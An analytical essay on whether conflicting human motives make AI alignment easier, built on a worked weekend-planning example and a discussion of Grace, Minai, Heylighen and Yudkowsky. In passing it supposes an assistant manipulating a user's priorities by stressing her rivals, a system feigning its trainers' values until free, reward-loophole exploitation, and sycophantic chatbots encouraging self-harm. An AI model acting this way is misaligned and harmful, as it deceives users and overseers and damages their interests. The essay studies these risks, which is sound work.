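- A: She works for most of the weekend and has dinner with friends.
- B: She spends most of the weekend with friends and works for one morning.
- C: She waits at home for a delivery.
- E: She works all weekend and cancels the dinner.

The table shows how well each plan satisfies her ambition and her wish for company. The last three columns show the weighted average of the two for three weights on ambition, with the rest of the weight on company.

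| Plan | Ambition | Company | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

C is never the best plan, because A and B are each better for both drives, so the assistant can reject it without knowing anything about the weights. The choice between A and B does depend on the weights, but if the weight on ambition is between 0.4 and 0.6, choosing the wrong one loses her at most 1 point. If she has no settled weights, neither choice is a mistake. To this extent, the example supports the view that inner conflict makes the task less demanding.

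Now suppose the assistant has learned about her ambition but not her wish for company. It chooses E, the worst plan for her friendships. Uncertainty about how to weigh the two drives doesn't excuse this choice, because the assistant hasn't weighed them at all.

How bad E is depends on how we reconcile the drives. With equal weights, E scores only half a point less than A or B, and it is the best plan if the weight on ambition is above 0.6. Under Nash's bargaining rule, if failing to agree is worth 0 to each drive, A and B both score 24, C scores 1 and E comes last with 0. The designers could instead require every plan to give each drive at least 2 points, which would allow A and B and exclude C and E, but they would then have to justify that minimum.

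If the options had been only A, B and C, the same assistant would have chosen A and seemed harmless, and she might never have noticed that it ignored her wish for company. A more capable assistant might find a plan that scores 12 for ambition and −20 for company, such as moving to a city where she knows nobody. It would prefer that plan even to E, although the move is worth −4 to her when the two motives have equal weight.

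The assistant could also change her weights to suit the plan. Suppose they start out equal, but the assistant keeps telling her how far ahead her rivals are until her weight on ambition reaches 0.7. E is then the best plan by her own weights, with 7 points against 6.5 for A.

### Precision and cost

People who disagree about whether inner conflict makes values easier to specify are often answering different questions. One is how precise the target is, and the other is how much harm comes from missing it. Someone guessing the number of sweets in a jar has an exact target, but a wrong guess does almost no harm. A family looking for a picnic spot on a cliff top has no exact target, since dozens of places would do and they may never agree on the best, but going over the edge would be fatal.

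Conflict between a person's motives mainly affects precision. It makes the choice between A and B less clear, but it doesn't make E any better for her friendships. We need to know which of the two questions each argument is about before we can judge what the conflict implies for AI.

### Values as a region

Grace argues that human values are a region, not a single point. People would probably still differ after any amount of reflection. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on arbitrary details of how she reflected. A slightly misaligned AI could therefore have the same values that she might have reached by reflecting.

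Grace concludes that some divergence from a person's own values is probably acceptable, meaning no worse than that person should expect if other people's values shaped the future. To predict disaster, we would have to show that AI won't be aligned closely enough, not just that it will be imperfectly aligned. Grace says that nobody knows how close is close enough.

This is a good objection to demanding an exact copy of human values, but the range of values a person might end up with differs from the range of outcomes that are good enough for all her motives. In the weekend example, A, B and E are each best for some version of her, including one who decides after reflection that ambition deserves a weight of 0.7. Only A and B give both drives at least 2 points. More inner conflict tends to widen the range of values she might end up with, because she could settle the conflict in more ways. It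 can also narrow the range of outcomes that are good enough for all her motives, because a plan has to satisfy each additional drive.

Grace also mentions a wider region of agents whose values differ from ours but who behave acceptably because it is in their interests. Human society relies on this, since even very bad people usually have reasons not to do anything too objectionable. Grace expects the region to be smaller for more capable agents, so we can't assume an advanced AI would fall inside it.

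### Bounded alignment

In *Position Paper*, the engineer Ali Minai (2025) proposes a standard that doesn't require an exact target. He models it on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, in which agents settle for good enough decisions because they can't find the best ones. Minai calls an AI boundedly aligned if its behaviour is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal" for almost everyone it affects. He thinks we should expect no more of AI than we do of well-behaved people and trained animals.

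Minai lowers the standard for alignment because he thinks perfect alignment is impossible, not because he thinks imperfect alignment is safe. One of his reasons is that no single set of human values exists for an AI to align with. Another is that usefulness and safety conflict. A robot that looks after people in a nursing home would need to act without constant instructions, revise its plans and deal with surprises, and the same abilities would allow it to disobey or deceive.

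His standard limits how often an AI behaves unacceptably, but not how much harm it does each time. If an assistant took 1,000 actions a day and 99.9% of them were acceptable, it would still do something unacceptable about once a day, which could be anything from sending a badly timed reminder to emptying a bank account. The comparison with people and animals also leaves out a difference in power. We can tolerate bad judgement in a colleague or a dog partly because other people can overrule the colleague and we can shut the door on the dog.

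"Almost everyone" would also be a poor standard if applied to the drives within one person. A plan could satisfy nine of a woman's ten drives and still leave her without any friends.

Minai thinks that even values an AI has learned deeply could fail under stress or change with experience, so he doesn't claim that his standard removes the danger. If AI becomes much more intelligent than people, we may be no more able to shape its attitudes than chimpanzees are to shape ours. He says we must either accept this risk or hope that such systems never arrive.

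### Conflict as a source of flexibility

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that conflicting values are useful. Evolution gave animals many separate mechanisms for rejecting bad actions before they could be fatal. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous, and pain makes it pull away from something sharp. In his account, the brain never combines all these mechanisms into one utility function.

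Heylighen thinks this arrangement makes animals adaptable. Hunger may overrule fear as an animal approaches food, until a twig cracks and fear makes it run. Competing mechanisms also moderate one another, so when one favors an extreme action, the others counteract it. He gives the example of people who eat without restraint when hungry and, once they are less hungry, remember that they want to lose weight. He considers such inconsistency useful rather than a defect.

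The twig example doesn't require inconsistency, since a single utility function can take account of a nearby predator as well as thirst. The dieter's behaviour may be inconsistent, but the habit she now wants to break may be one that helped her ancestors through food shortages.

The point about moderation is more useful to designers. An assistant that checked each plan separately against her ambition and her wish for company could reject E, however highly it scored on ambition. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal in a complex world means keeping many variables within acceptable limits, not maximising one number. The minimum of 2 points for each drive is such a limit. But the check protects only the drives that the designers have listed. Heylighen also discusses King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he would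 need to eat.

Heylighen believes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, largely avoid Midas's mistake because they absorb many human values from the texts they learn from. If someone asked such a model to maximise the production of paperclips, he argues, it would never propose making them out of people, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He adds that no system could explore every possible sequence of actions in pursuit of one goal, because there are too many to compute.

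Heylighen's argument about computation doesn't fully support his conclusion. He estimates that a chess game allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, yet programs whose only goal is to win beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of them. A system can find a harmful plan without finding the best possible one, even if, as he could reply, the world lacks the fixed rules of chess. His argument about plausible text is more persuasive for a model that only continues text than for one that developers have also trained by rewarding results. Heylighen himself warns that systems exploit loopholes in whatever measure their designers reward, and that sycophantic chatbots have encouraged some users in delusions and self-harm. Those chatbots satisfied a user's wish for agreement but harmed nearly everything else the user cared about.

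### How small is the acceptable region?

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argues that leaving out one part of what people value can ruin a future, even if that future scores highly on the remaining parts. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom. It might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making discoveries or helping friends, but not care whether it actually did either. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every omission would be so serious, only that more than one would be.

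Yudkowsky claims that acceptable futures are rare among all possible ones, even if they differ greatly from one another. He says he would welcome a future full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, so he doesn't require the future to copy present human tastes exactly. His claim is compatible with inner conflict and with Grace's region.

A rough calculation shows how the set of acceptable futures can be both vaguely defined and small. Heylighen imagines a shopper with 24 criteria for a purchase. Suppose a future also has to satisfy 24 independent criteria, and that half of all possible futures are acceptable on each. A randomly chosen future then has a 0.5²⁴ chance of satisfying all of them, or about 1 in 17 million. If inner conflict makes people less particular, so that 60% of possible futures are acceptable on each criterion, the chance is about 80 times higher but still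 only about 1 in 210,000.

However, nobody plans to pick a future at random, and Grace's main reply is that trained systems make a different kind of error. Human faces could be called fragile, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn from photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, and someone listing all human values from memory might forget boredom. If AI learns values as well as it has learned faces, Grace suggests, it may carry them out better than people do.

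The comparison is fair for values that are well represented in the training data. But an assistant that learned about our ambitious woman from her work email could miss the value she places on her friends, even if the learning process worked correctly. A system could also learn what she values without adopting it as its own goal. Grace acknowledges a related danger, that a system might pretend to have the values its trainers want until it is free to pursue others.

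Another difference is that a program that generates faces is built to produce typical ones, whereas an assistant may search for the plan with the highest score. This matters little if its errors are small for every plan it could choose. If its estimates are never off by more than half a point, she loses at most 1 point, because it can overrate the plan it picks by half a point and underrate the best plan by half a point. But an assistant whose only information is about her ambition gives E a score of 10, when E is worth 5 with equal weights. It overrates E by 5 and A by only 2.5. Its error is larger for the more extreme plan, so searching for the highest score tends to lead it to the plans it overrates most.

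We don't know how often trained systems will make large errors of this kind. The faces example, the bored universe example and the fact of inner conflict also don't show how much harm such an error would do. Inner conflict gives designers a reason to stop looking for the one correct weighting of a person's drives, but they still have to find out which drives the person has and the minimum each one requires.

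### When she can change her mind

The harm from a miss also depends on whether the person can correct it. If the assistant chooses E once, she loses a dinner and can tell it to do better next weekend. If it chooses E every weekend for a year, her friends may stop inviting her, and she may get used to their absence. She would then have less reason to complain, because the drive the assistant neglected would have weakened.

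Her complaints are therefore most useful early, while both drives still influence what she says. The assistant could ask her before it cancels the first dinner, and ask again on a day when she isn't worried about work. If it still can't tell how she weighs the two drives, it has good reason to favour plans she can reverse. She can make up for a weekend of work by seeing her friends the following week, but she can't as easily undo selling her flat and moving to another city.
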